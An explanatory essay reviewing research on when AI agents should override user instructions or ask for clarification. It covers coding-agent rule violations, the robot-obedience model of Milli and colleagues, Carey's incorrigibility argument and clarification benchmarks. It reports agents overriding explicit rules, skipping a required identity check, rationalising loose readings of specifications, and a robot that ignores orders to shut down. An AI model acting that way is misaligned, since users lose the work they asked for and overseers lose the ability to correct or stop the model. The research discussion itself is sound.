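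The counts also don't show why an agent broke an instruction. *ContextCov* (2026) separates instructions that an agent fails to consider from those it overrides in favour of common coding patterns. Only the second kind is strictly a wrong override, but the user has to deal with the result either way. When an agent exceeded its task, one of Mittal and colleagues' participants threw away all its changes and made the small fix by hand.

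Tang (2026) measured such overrides more directly in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*. Each of 12 programming tasks came with six rules, two of which went against the way a model would normally write the code. The models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the unusual ones. In 36 of the 47 failures, the model used its usual method.

All 36 failures came from two web-page tasks with unusual styling rules, which the models broke in 17 of 21 and 19 of 21 attempts. In a follow-up with eight odd rules of other kinds, every failure involved a ban on one standard Python library. The model broke that ban every time but always followed an instruction to use print statements instead of the usual logging tools. The average compliance rate of 90.5% therefore describes hardly any individual rule, since the models nearly always followed most rules and nearly always broke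 a few.

Real projects show a similar split. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 changes made by agents with the written instructions of 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never.

Sometimes an agent breaks a requirement by reading it too loosely. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a task that required a function to repair failed data fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had worked. The agent considered a design that did this, but then chose one that could overwrite the good fields, in order to keep some error messages that the task never mentioned. It called the new design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests,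 so the whole task counted as a failure.

Here the agent used charitable interpretation to defend its own preference. Wang and Zhang asked agents where they thought they could handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna reported such choices in 61 of 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105, including some choices the agents had not yet settled.

### When the result is right anyway

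An agent can break an instruction and still produce a good result. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) studied 424 customer-service conversations by three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A language model extracted rules from the agents' instructions and checked whether the agents followed them. Claude achieved a perfect outcome in 58 conversations, but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them.

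Some of the violations look harmless. For instance, the rules told Claude to use a calculator tool, but it sometimes added up prices itself. Skipping the tool saves time if the sum is correct, and Sharma and colleagues ask whether the disobedience is then a strength or a flaw. They don't settle the question, but they suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from advice.

A correct result in one conversation is weak evidence that a rule was unnecessary. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required identity check. Skipping the check does no harm when the caller really is the customer, but the rule exists to stop impostors, so an agent that judges it by ordinary cases will always find it pointless.

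The agent therefore needs to know what a rule is for before it can safely decide that the rule doesn't apply. In the payment example, it knows that the owner wants customers to pay for their orders, and it can see from the logs that they already have. With the identity check, the agent would have to know that the caller is genuine, which is what the check is supposed to establish.

The 48 out of 58 figure includes both serious and trivial violations. Claude's most common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which rarely matters to the customer. Customer-service agents also work under fixed company procedures, so the rate may be quite different for coding agents.

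### Signs that an odd requirement is intended

Consider the refund team again. Its request for duplicate charges looks like a mistake, but the project could contain good evidence that it isn't.

A comment in the code might explain that the refund exercise needs duplicates. As with the odd Ultimatum Game rule, a reason that fits is strong evidence of intent. A test that expects two charges is also good evidence, because its author had to state the odd requirement again in a different form. The test is much weaker evidence if a program generated it from the existing code, because it would reproduce any mistake in that code.

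A record of a past decision can be even stronger evidence than a comment or test. If a colleague once proposed removing the duplicate charges and the team refused, the team had considered the ordinary behaviour and rejected it. Whoever wrote a comment or test may never have thought of the alternative.

However, an agent shouldn't trust every comment. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that comments in a project can lead agents to drop explicit instructions that conflict with security or privacy. Anyone who can edit the code could plant such a comment.

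Written rules also go out of date. Many projects have an instruction file that coding agents read before they start work. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which this file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20.

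Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's general instructions, telling the agents to follow the existing code in such conflicts and report each one. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

The sentence worked because the file was always the outdated source. If a team writes down a new convention before updating the code, the same sentence will cause a wrong override. The project's version history can help distinguish these cases, because a rule newer than the code it contradicts is probably a deliberate change, while an older one has probably been forgotten.

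Where a team records an odd requirement may matter as much as how clearly the team words it. Agents in Xu and Wu's experiment nearly always obeyed a written rule, but agents in TiGanEval often replaced documented rules with their own. One possible reason, which Xu and Wu suggest, is that agent software presents the instruction file to the model as an instruction but presents other files as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. A README like Marek's would reach the model as tool output.

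A requirement that exists only as a side effect of the code is even easier to lose. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old business system to new software kept the rules that the old code enforced through explicit checks. It dropped others that were implicit in optional settings and database filters, including one that stopped users from deleting certain default codes.

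## When a robot should overrule an order

A coding agent is sometimes right to depart from its instructions, for example to make sure that a shop charges each customer only once. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled mathematically when a machine should overrule the person giving it orders. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should hand over control if its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches on manual driving by accident.

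In the model, the person gives one order per round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The robot has the same goal as the person, but only the person knows what it is. Every action has features, such as a route's speed or smoothness. The goal is a set of weights, one for each feature, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features.

The person knows what she wants but makes mistakes. She orders each action with probability proportional to exp(value ÷ β), so she usually orders good actions and occasionally bad ones. A higher β here means more mistakes, whereas in inverse reward design it meant more trust. At β = 2, she is about 2.7 times as likely to order an action as one worth 2 points less.

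Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order. They also measure its autonomy advantage, which is how much more value it gains, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can only gain an advantage by sometimes disobeying.

### What the ideal robot gains

The ideal robot starts with a prior over possible goals, updates it after every order, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's autonomy advantage is never negative. Obeying is always one of its options, so if it picks the best option given everything it knows, it can't do worse on average than a robot that always obeys.

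They also prove that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. If she never errs, each order is the best action under every goal that fits her orders so far, so the robot has no reason to do anything else. If she does err, the robot eventually learns her goal and follows only the orders that serve it. A more error-prone person can gain more from such a robot in the long run, but her orders are noisier evidence of her goal, so the robot takes longer to learn it.

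The guarantee holds for the average person, but not for every person. Suppose ten passengers tell a robot taxi to take a slow road. Nine of them pressed the wrong button, and each loses 1 point if the robot obeys. The tenth really wants the slow road and loses 5 points if the robot overrules her. The passengers lose 9 points in total if the robot obeys everyone and 5 if it overrules everyone, so the ideal robot overrules all ten. The tenth passenger can still get the robot to obey her by ordering the slow road again on later trips.

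Milli and colleagues also studied a simpler robot, which picks the goal that makes the orders so far most likely and ignores how common that goal is. This best-fit robot follows the first order whenever some goal would make that order the best action, provided the designer caps the size of the weights. No robot that infers goals from orders is more obedient to a first order. It would take the tenth passenger down the slow road on her first trip, but it would do the same for the nine passengers who didn't want to go there.

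The best-fit robot is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about how often people err. The ideal robot needs that error rate to decide how many odd orders should outweigh its prior. The best-fit robot has no prior, so if it believes the person's β is twice its true value, it doubles its estimate of every weight, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

### An order that no goal explains

All of this assumes that the robot's list of features is complete. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the actions are taxi routes and the features are speed and smoothness. Route A is slow and bumpy, route B is average on both, and route C is fast and smooth.

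Let s be the sum of the passenger's two weights. Route A is worth −s, route B is worth 0, and route C is worth s. C is best if s is positive, A is best if s is negative, and all three are equally good if s is zero. No goal makes B better than both of the others, so if the passenger orders B, the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

But suppose that route B runs along the sea and the passenger likes the view. She gives speed and smoothness a weight of 1 each and the view a weight of 3. For her, B is worth 3, C is worth 2 and A is worth −2. Her order was correct, and she loses a point on every trip when the robot drives C instead. The robot wrongly overrides her because its model has no feature for the view.

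Repeating the order won't help her. In the robot's model, a passenger who keeps ordering B probably cares very little about speed or smoothness, so the three routes are worth about the same to her and she picks almost at random. If the robot at first expected passengers to like fast, smooth rides, each order for B moves its estimate of s closer to zero, but the estimate stays positive and the robot keeps driving C. Alice, by contrast, could convince Rob that she liked grass by choosing it again, because liking grass was on his list of possible goals.

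### Too few features and too many

Milli and colleagues simulated best-fit robots that had too few or too many features. The person's goal depended on ten features, β was 2, and the robot had ten random actions to choose from in each round. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right ones, but they still reached the highest possible advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

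A robot whose model of what people want is missing a feature mistakes good orders for errors, as the taxi did. Extra features make the robot more likely to accept an order, because they give it more ways to explain the order as somebody's best choice.

A simplified case shows roughly how large the loss is. Suppose the person cares equally about ten features, and the robot knows only some of them but has learned their weights perfectly. If the actions vary at random, as in the simulations, the value of the robot's choices is proportional to the square root of the share of features it knows. It achieves 95% of the best possible value when it knows nine features, 84% with seven, 77% with six and 71% with five. If following the person's orders achieves 80%, the robot should overrule them only if it knows at least seven features.

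Designers will probably list the features that most people care about, so a person with an unusual goal is the most likely to care about a feature they left out. Suppose a robot's model includes nine features, which are all that most users care about. One user gives each of them a weight of 1, like everyone else, but also gives a weight of 3 to a tenth feature that the model lacks. Once the robot has learned the weights of its nine features, its choices achieve 100% of the possible value for the other users but only 71% for her, however many more orders she gives.

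### A trial period

Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard based on the best-fit robot's willingness to follow first orders. The robot obeys for a fixed number of rounds, then checks whether it would have followed each of those orders if that order had been the first. If the robot has the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would have refused, it probably lacks a feature the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of her goal.

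In the simulations, the trial lasted ten orders. Robots with missing features did better with the trial than without it, and robots with the right features did just as well either way.

The trial is good at detecting a robot that lacks many features. With only one feature, the best action is always the one with the most or least of it, so the robot can explain only two of ten possible orders. But with nine features and ten random actions, every action is the best under some set of weights. A robot that lacks just one feature will therefore pass the trial, even with the user who gives that feature a weight of 3. It will then start overruling her, although her orders were better than its choices.

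The trial looks at each order separately, so it can't detect whether one goal explains them all. A passenger who takes the coast road on Monday, a slow ferry on Tuesday and a cliff path on Wednesday may have a plausible motive for each trip, but only a wish to be near the sea explains all three.

A robot can also pass the trial because its model of the world is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the person always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes, and then performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to stop.

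Carey's main objection is that disobedience is guaranteed not to hurt on average only if the robot's beliefs are right. In one of his examples, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's goal. One robot in ten has a reversed sign in its code and counts the −50 as +54. For that robot, the risky action scores higher under every possible goal, so no order can change its choice. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

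Code that shuts the robot down on command brings the average back up to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the places where the command works. Carey therefore wants a small, separately checked module that can stop the robot even if the rest of its code is wrong. A reward judge has no such stop button unless someone builds one, for example by letting the user pause training and read the judge's verdicts.

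### Input the robot can't explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea with real people in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot measures how well each goal on its list explains what a person does. If even the best one fits badly, the robot has low confidence in all of them and infers that something is missing from the list.

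Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of possible goals included keeping the cup away from a laptop but not away from the person. When people steered around the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they steered around their own bodies, its confidence was correctly low for every goal on the list.

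The method failed when the same path could serve both goals. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the person was protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this gets worse as a robot's list of goals grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong goal that fits. Adding features makes a robot more obedient but less able to detect that it has misunderstood.

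In a second study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, such as the angle of the cup, an ordinary learning robot changed its behaviour in other ways, for instance carrying the cup at a different height. The robot that measured its confidence made far fewer of these unwanted changes. The participants noticed the difference but didn't feel this robot understood them any better.

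When Bobu and colleagues' robot can't explain a correction, it learns little or nothing from it and keeps its old goal. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys instead. If a user has an unusual goal, the first robot falls back on its default and the second does what she asked. The case for obeying is that it limits the damage, because an obedient robot does exactly as well as the person's own orders, while a robot that trusts an incomplete model can do much worse. Ignoring the input makes the most sense when it is an accident, such as a bumped arm, which no goal would explain. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people act.

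A better response is to find out what is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot whose confidence falls below a threshold stops adjusting its weights and starts learning a new feature from the person. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to add the missing feature from a spoken correction. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes features that don't matter for the task. The passenger could correct her taxi in the same way by saying that she likes to see the sea.

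The broadening step relies on the language model's estimate of what people usually want, so it can reintroduce the default. If a user is worried about one borrowed laptop, the robot also keeps away from phones and calculators. The extra caution is harmless in most kitchens, but the same step could replace a narrow, unusual wish with a common one that the user doesn't have.

### Does the person mean to teach?

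A robot that infers people's goals must also assume something about why they act as they do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two such assumptions. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, meaning that she simply pursues her goal. A pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses actions that will teach the robot what her goal is.

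In their example, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks both answers are equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, puts it at zero because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot has become certain from weak evidence.

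Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because her teaching is meant to help that robot. A literal person, in turn, does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot makes the best possible use of literal behaviour. So if the robot has to be wrong about the person, it is safer for it to wrongly assume she is literal than to wrongly assume she is pedagogic.

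They checked this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through small grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible goals for a robot to tell apart. In one condition, people were asked only to score points. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch them, and they earned a bonus for the learner's score. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

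Part of the reason is that people told to teach don't all do it. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help, since a model that is better at predicting what people do can still be worse at working out what they want.

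### The price of being literal

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) answer that a literal robot can be impossible to steer toward an unlikely goal. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The usual shape needs one new block at the side and one on top, while the unusual shape needs both at the side.

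Suppose 10% of people want the unusual shape, which requires them to place their block at the side. People who want the usual shape can place theirs in either position, and the literal robot assumes that they choose at random. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises its probability for the unusual shape from 10% to only 18%, so it puts its own block on top to complete the usual shape. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot also completes the usual shape, so she can't get the unusual one whichever position she chooses. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the unusual shape is below one third.

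A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted the usual shape would have put her block on top, because that move can't be misunderstood. It therefore treats a block at the side as a signal for the unusual shape, however unlikely that shape was at the start. The table gives the share of people who get the shape they want when 10% want the unusual one, derived from the rules of the game.

| How people place their block | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
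|---|---|---|
| They only think about the shape | 90% | 55% |
| They choose it as a signal | 90% | 100% |

The table matches Milli and Dragan's ranking, since the literal robot is much safer when it doesn't know what people are doing. But its 90% comes entirely from people who want the usual shape. In both rows, everyone who wants the unusual shape fails with the literal robot and succeeds with the pedagogic robot. The pedagogic robot scores 55% because it misreads half of the people who want the usual shape, who put a block at the side without meaning anything by it.

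Lazarski and Fisac's guarantee applies only to tasks where the person loses nothing by signalling, and only if she is almost perfectly rational. They demonstrated it by calculation, not with people. If the user can write, it is easier for her to tell the robot which shape she wants.

The robot could also try to learn what kind of person it is dealing with. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. The models followed building instructions from two speakers, who sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. One speaker left out only what the context supplied. The natural guess was wrong for eight of the other speaker's twelve incomplete instructions, and the models found out the right answer after each attempt.

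With the unreliable speaker, Claude Opus 4.5 still made the natural guess 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%. That guess was reasonable, since it was still right a third of the time and the models had little else to go on. Their confidence ratings are more informative. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated its confidence 0.6 points lower with the unreliable speaker, Gemini 0.28 and Claude only 0.1. All three remained confident when an instruction was complete, so GPT-5.1, at least, had become less confident in the details it filled in but not in what the speaker said.

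### Orders outside the situation they were meant for

In the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues, simulated listeners that took a guide's message literally did worse than those that inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking. The researchers gave each message to the listeners, which then picked 25 mushrooms and learned from the results. They measured regret, the total value a listener missed by not always picking the best mushroom available. Regret was 12.14 for a listener with no message, 10.23 for the literal listener, and 9.55 for the inferring listener.

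The literal listener treated an instruction as a standing order, but 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best kind. A listener told to take solid green mushrooms learned quickly at first, because those were good. But it had to keep taking them even after its experience suggested that spotted green ones were better.

The 57% doesn't mean that the guides were careless. There were nine kinds of mushroom and each patch contained three, so the best kind was missing from two-thirds of the patches. A guide who named the best mushroom in front of the tourist would usually name one that was second-best in another patch. The listener went wrong by applying an instruction that was right for one patch to every patch.

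This result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's because the two papers mean different things by "literal". Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers a goal from what the person does but doesn't assume that she is teaching. Sumers and colleagues' literal listener carries out an instruction without inferring anything from it, much like the blindly obedient robot of 2017. A robot can therefore follow both findings by treating an order as evidence of a goal without assuming that the order is meant to teach. Sumers and colleagues' best listener also avoided making a fixed assumption about the guide, a mistake that hurt the pedagogic robot's performance.

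The 2017 result limits how far a robot should take such inferences. In the patch the guide can see, she may have reasons that the robot's features don't cover, so when the robot can't explain her order, it has reason to doubt its model and obey. It has much less reason to obey in a patch she has never seen, because she didn't choose the order for that patch.

Sumers and colleagues also found that the best reading depends on whether the person gives an instruction or a description. For instructions, inferring the guide's goal raised the average reward in future patches by 0.42 compared with the literal reading. For descriptions, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1", it lowered the reward by 0.07. The guides nearly always described the mushrooms truthfully, but the inferring listener allowed for exaggeration and so trusted them too little.

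## When to ask instead of guessing

The robots in the last section mostly had to infer from a person's orders what she wanted. They could also have asked her, as the flight-booking program did in active inverse reward design. But a question takes up her time, so a machine needs a way to decide when it is worth asking.

In the late 1960s, the programmer Warren Teitelman built DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which chose whether to ask or guess when it found a typing error. It ran inside a Lisp programming system. Teitelman recalls in *History of Interlisp* that he got the idea while using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. Any competent Lisp programmer watching him would have understood what he was typing without knowing what his program was for, so he thought a computer could do the same.

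### Do What I Mean

DWIM ran only after an error, typically when the code named a function that didn't exist. It then searched a list of the user's frequently used names for the closest match. According to the manual's chapter *Automatic Error Correction*, two words were closer if they had fewer mismatched letters or were longer, and swapped or doubled letters didn't count as mismatches. DWIM would probably change "VONS" to CONS, a common Lisp function. "CONZ" is equally close to CONS and COND, so DWIM didn't guess and let the error stand.

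In trusting mode, DWIM made most corrections immediately and printed a message about each. In cautious mode, the initial setting, it proposed each change to a stored program and waited for approval. If the user didn't answer in time, DWIM usually made the change. Teitelman recalls that people would start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

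Users could accept this because they could undo any correction with a short command, even after doing other work (Teitelman, 1972, *Automated programmering*). The manual argues that a wrong correction does no harm, because the program had already hit an error and the user would have had to step in anyway. A footnote makes an exception for a correction that destroys data before the user can interrupt it, but adds that this had not yet happened.

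In a well-known story from the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, a colleague of Teitelman's typed a command to delete his backup files. DWIM found none, treated the command as one to delete all his files, and deleted about half a dozen before he could stop it. The story gives no name or date, and Teitelman's history of DWIM doesn't mention it, so it may be partly folklore.

Critics also joked that DWIM stood for "Do What Teitelman Means". In *Evolution of Lisp*, Gabriel and Steele report the complaint that DWIM corrected only the typing mistakes Teitelman tended to make, but they don't say whether the complaint was fair. Teitelman wrote in his 1972 paper that users could adjust the spelling corrector to their own habits. For example, it was more careful about swapped letters with two-finger typists, because they swap letters less often than fast typists. A reward judge could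 face the same complaint if its defaults reflect what its developers would want instead of what the user wants.

Correcting a goal is harder for a reward judge than correcting input was for DWIM, which acted only after the literal reading had failed. A goal such as "Reject any offer above 40%" produces no error message. If the judge wrongly corrects it, the agent is trained on a different goal when the original would have worked, and undoing the mistake means training the agent again.

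### The price of a question

Bila and colleagues set an exact penalty for asking questions in the second part of their block-building experiment, a game called Build What I Mean. The two speakers, Pia and Lisa, each gave 20 instructions, of which 12 were incomplete. The natural guess, copying the colour or size of the structure just built, was always right for Pia but only 4 times in 12 for Lisa.

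The model could ask one question per instruction, and another model gave it a correct answer. The scoring was:

- +10 points for a correct structure;
- −10 points for an incorrect one;
- −5 points for a question.

The researchers added the charge because, in a pilot with free questions, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

Let p be the chance that a guess is right, and assume that the model makes no building mistakes. The average scores are then

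guessing: 10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking: 10 − 5 = 5

Guessing earns 20p − 10 points on average, where p is the chance that the guess is right, and asking earns 5. Guessing is therefore better only when p is above 75%, so a model whose guess has a 70% chance of being right should still ask. The model should guess with Pia, since that earns 10 points, but ask Lisa, since a guess would be right only a third of the time and lose 3.3 points on average.

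The model doesn't know which speaker is reliable, but each answer also shows whether the natural guess would have been right. Suppose the model considers reliable and unreliable speakers equally likely. Its first guess would be right 67% of the time (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓), so it should ask. If the answer matches the natural guess, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the speaker is reliable to 75%, and the chance that the next guess is right to 83%. The model should then stop asking. If the answer doesn't match, the speaker must be unreliable, and the model should keep asking.

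None of the three models did this. The table shows how many questions they asked each speaker on average, with three ideal strategies for comparison. The points are totals for all 40 instructions, calculated from accuracy and the number of questions.

| Player | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
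| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Flawless builder, never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Flawless builder, asks both | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Flawless builder, asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked, while Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap. Gemini was more accurate but ended with fewer points, because it lost about 119 points by asking questions and gained only about 100 by building better. Claude asked Lisa slightly more often than Pia, but each model played only about four sessions, so the difference may be due to chance.

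Two of the three models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, had rated themselves less confident with Lisa's gaps in the first part of the experiment, which reflected her lower reliability. GPT-5.1 showed the largest difference, yet it asked Lisa no questions. A model can evidently report doubt without acting on it, so a judge that reports low confidence in an odd goal may still score by its guess.

The models' comments suggest one reason. When they were asked to compare the speakers, their answers described Lisa as leaving out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. If a model attributes the problem to missing information and not to Lisa's habit of leaving out things the context can't supply, it has no basis for treating the same gap differently when it comes from Pia.

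People did adjust to the speaker. In an earlier version of the task, the participants who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though they got no answers. However, half of the participants never asked anything, and the others lost no points for asking, so these figures don't show that people would have played this game well.

### Do newer models ask better questions?

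Those three models date from 2025, but the newest models still rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases.

Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. Even asking about a missing requirement often didn't help. On the information tasks, agents did so 33 times and eventually met the requirement in only 10 of those cases. The program playing the user may be part of the reason, because it limited what agents could find out by asking.

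How often an agent asks seems to depend more on the model than on the situation. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for confirmation in 38.3% of runs with one agent program and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The agent program can also matter. One model asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own program, perhaps because it includes asking the user as an explicit action.

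A user can also change an agent's behaviour by saying when she wants to be consulted. When users in *PersonaCUABench* asked to review an action first, the agents asked them a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when users told the agents to go ahead. Such instructions are a crude version of the thresholds that Horvitz let LookOut's users set.

Asking more often can improve a model's results. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of long coding conversations, found that most models asked for input on fewer than 20% of turns. Claude Opus 5 asked much more often, which helped it work out what users wanted and pass more of the tests on its code.

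Telling a model to ask may not work. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained the model with two rewards. One rises when the user's reply makes the right answer more predictable, and the other depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Gemini seemed to lack the second reward in the building game.

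### Asking before training

A judge that scores an agent's behaviour usually has nobody to ask. The judges that Wang and colleagues tested saw only finished records, so they had to guess whenever it was unclear which of a user's requests still applied. A judge in a training run faces the same problem thousands of times, often when the user isn't available to answer.

The best time to ask is therefore before training, when one answer can settle how the judge scores every round. In the building game, a wrong guess turns +10 into −10, a loss of 20 points, while asking a question loses 5. If the same reading governs n rounds and the chance of a misreading is 1 − p, guessing loses 20 × n × (1 − p) points on average, so asking is better whenever that chance is above 1 in 4n. This threshold is the earlier 25% for a single round, and 1 in 40,000 for 10,000 rounds, the number in Kwon and colleagues'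 Ultimatum Game.

That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a round of practice has much lower stakes for the user than a real negotiation, and she may notice the problem and stop the training early. But asking a question takes the same effort however long the training lasts, while the harm from a misreading grows. Guessing can therefore be the wrong choice for a judge over a whole training run, even if it would be right for a single offer.

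In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 agent tasks and supplied it at a set point in the work. For tasks that used a range of online tools, the table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
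|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A late answer about the goal helped almost not at all, because the agent had already built on the wrong goal. Information about the data source stayed somewhat useful for longer, probably because agents could find part of it themselves. But when it arrived near the end, the agents did worse than if they had never received it. Some of these results come from only a handful of tasks.

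When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask, none asked early enough about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Questions asked before training can't cover everything, though. Nobody may think to ask the job seeker who forgot to mention her hours about a seventy-hour week until the agent accepts one. The judge could be allowed to answer "unsure" as well as yes or no. The training program could then skip the round, as Kwon and colleagues' program did when it found no verdict in GPT-3's reply, and save the case for the user. After a short trial run, she could settle all the doubtful cases at once, before the agent had learned much from any of them.

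### Questions that expose a slip

Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to find out whether someone meant an odd goal. Suppose a user writes "reject any offer above 40%" because he thinks the percentage is the other player's share. He would say yes, because he is sure, and the judge would then reward the wrong behavior. An open question such as "Can you tell me more about your goal?" may only get him to repeat the sentence. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that models tend to ask generic, safe questions like this one unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty.

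The judge would do better to ask him about specific offers, such as, "The other player has $100 and offers you $50. Should your player accept or refuse? What if the offer is $20?" Under the rule as written, the player refuses the $50 and accepts the $20. This user wants to refuse both, because either offer leaves the other player with more than 40%, so his answer about the $20 would reveal the misunderstanding. Someone who typed "above" but meant "below" would accept the $50 and refuse the $20.

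A question like this helps only if the possible readings lead to different outcomes. If the judge is unsure whether a user wants to refuse everything below 60%, and its default threshold is 30%, it should ask about an offer of 45%. Asking about 10% or 80% wouldn't help, since both rules refuse the first and accept the second. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents by looking for questions whose answers would change what the program does. With all four agents tested, it was better than the comparison methods at asking the necessary questions and leaving out the rest.

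The wording of the judge's question also matters. In one building-game example, GPT-5.1 asked how many blue blocks to stack and added "should it also be 4 blocks tall like the green stack?" Naming the guess makes the question quick to answer and shows the speaker what the model has assumed, but it can also encourage the speaker to agree. If a judge asks "You meant below 40%, right?", a user who did mean "above" could say yes without thinking, and the question would then cause a wrong override. Showing both outcomes side by side, with neither preselected, avoids pushing the user toward the default.

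The judge can also ask the user what the player is for, because a reason that fits the rule is strong evidence that the user means it. Writing a reason takes more effort than choosing between two outcomes, so it makes sense to ask for one only when a mistake would be serious or the user's choice leaves some doubt. But a reason can also help the judge later, in situations the goal doesn't mention.

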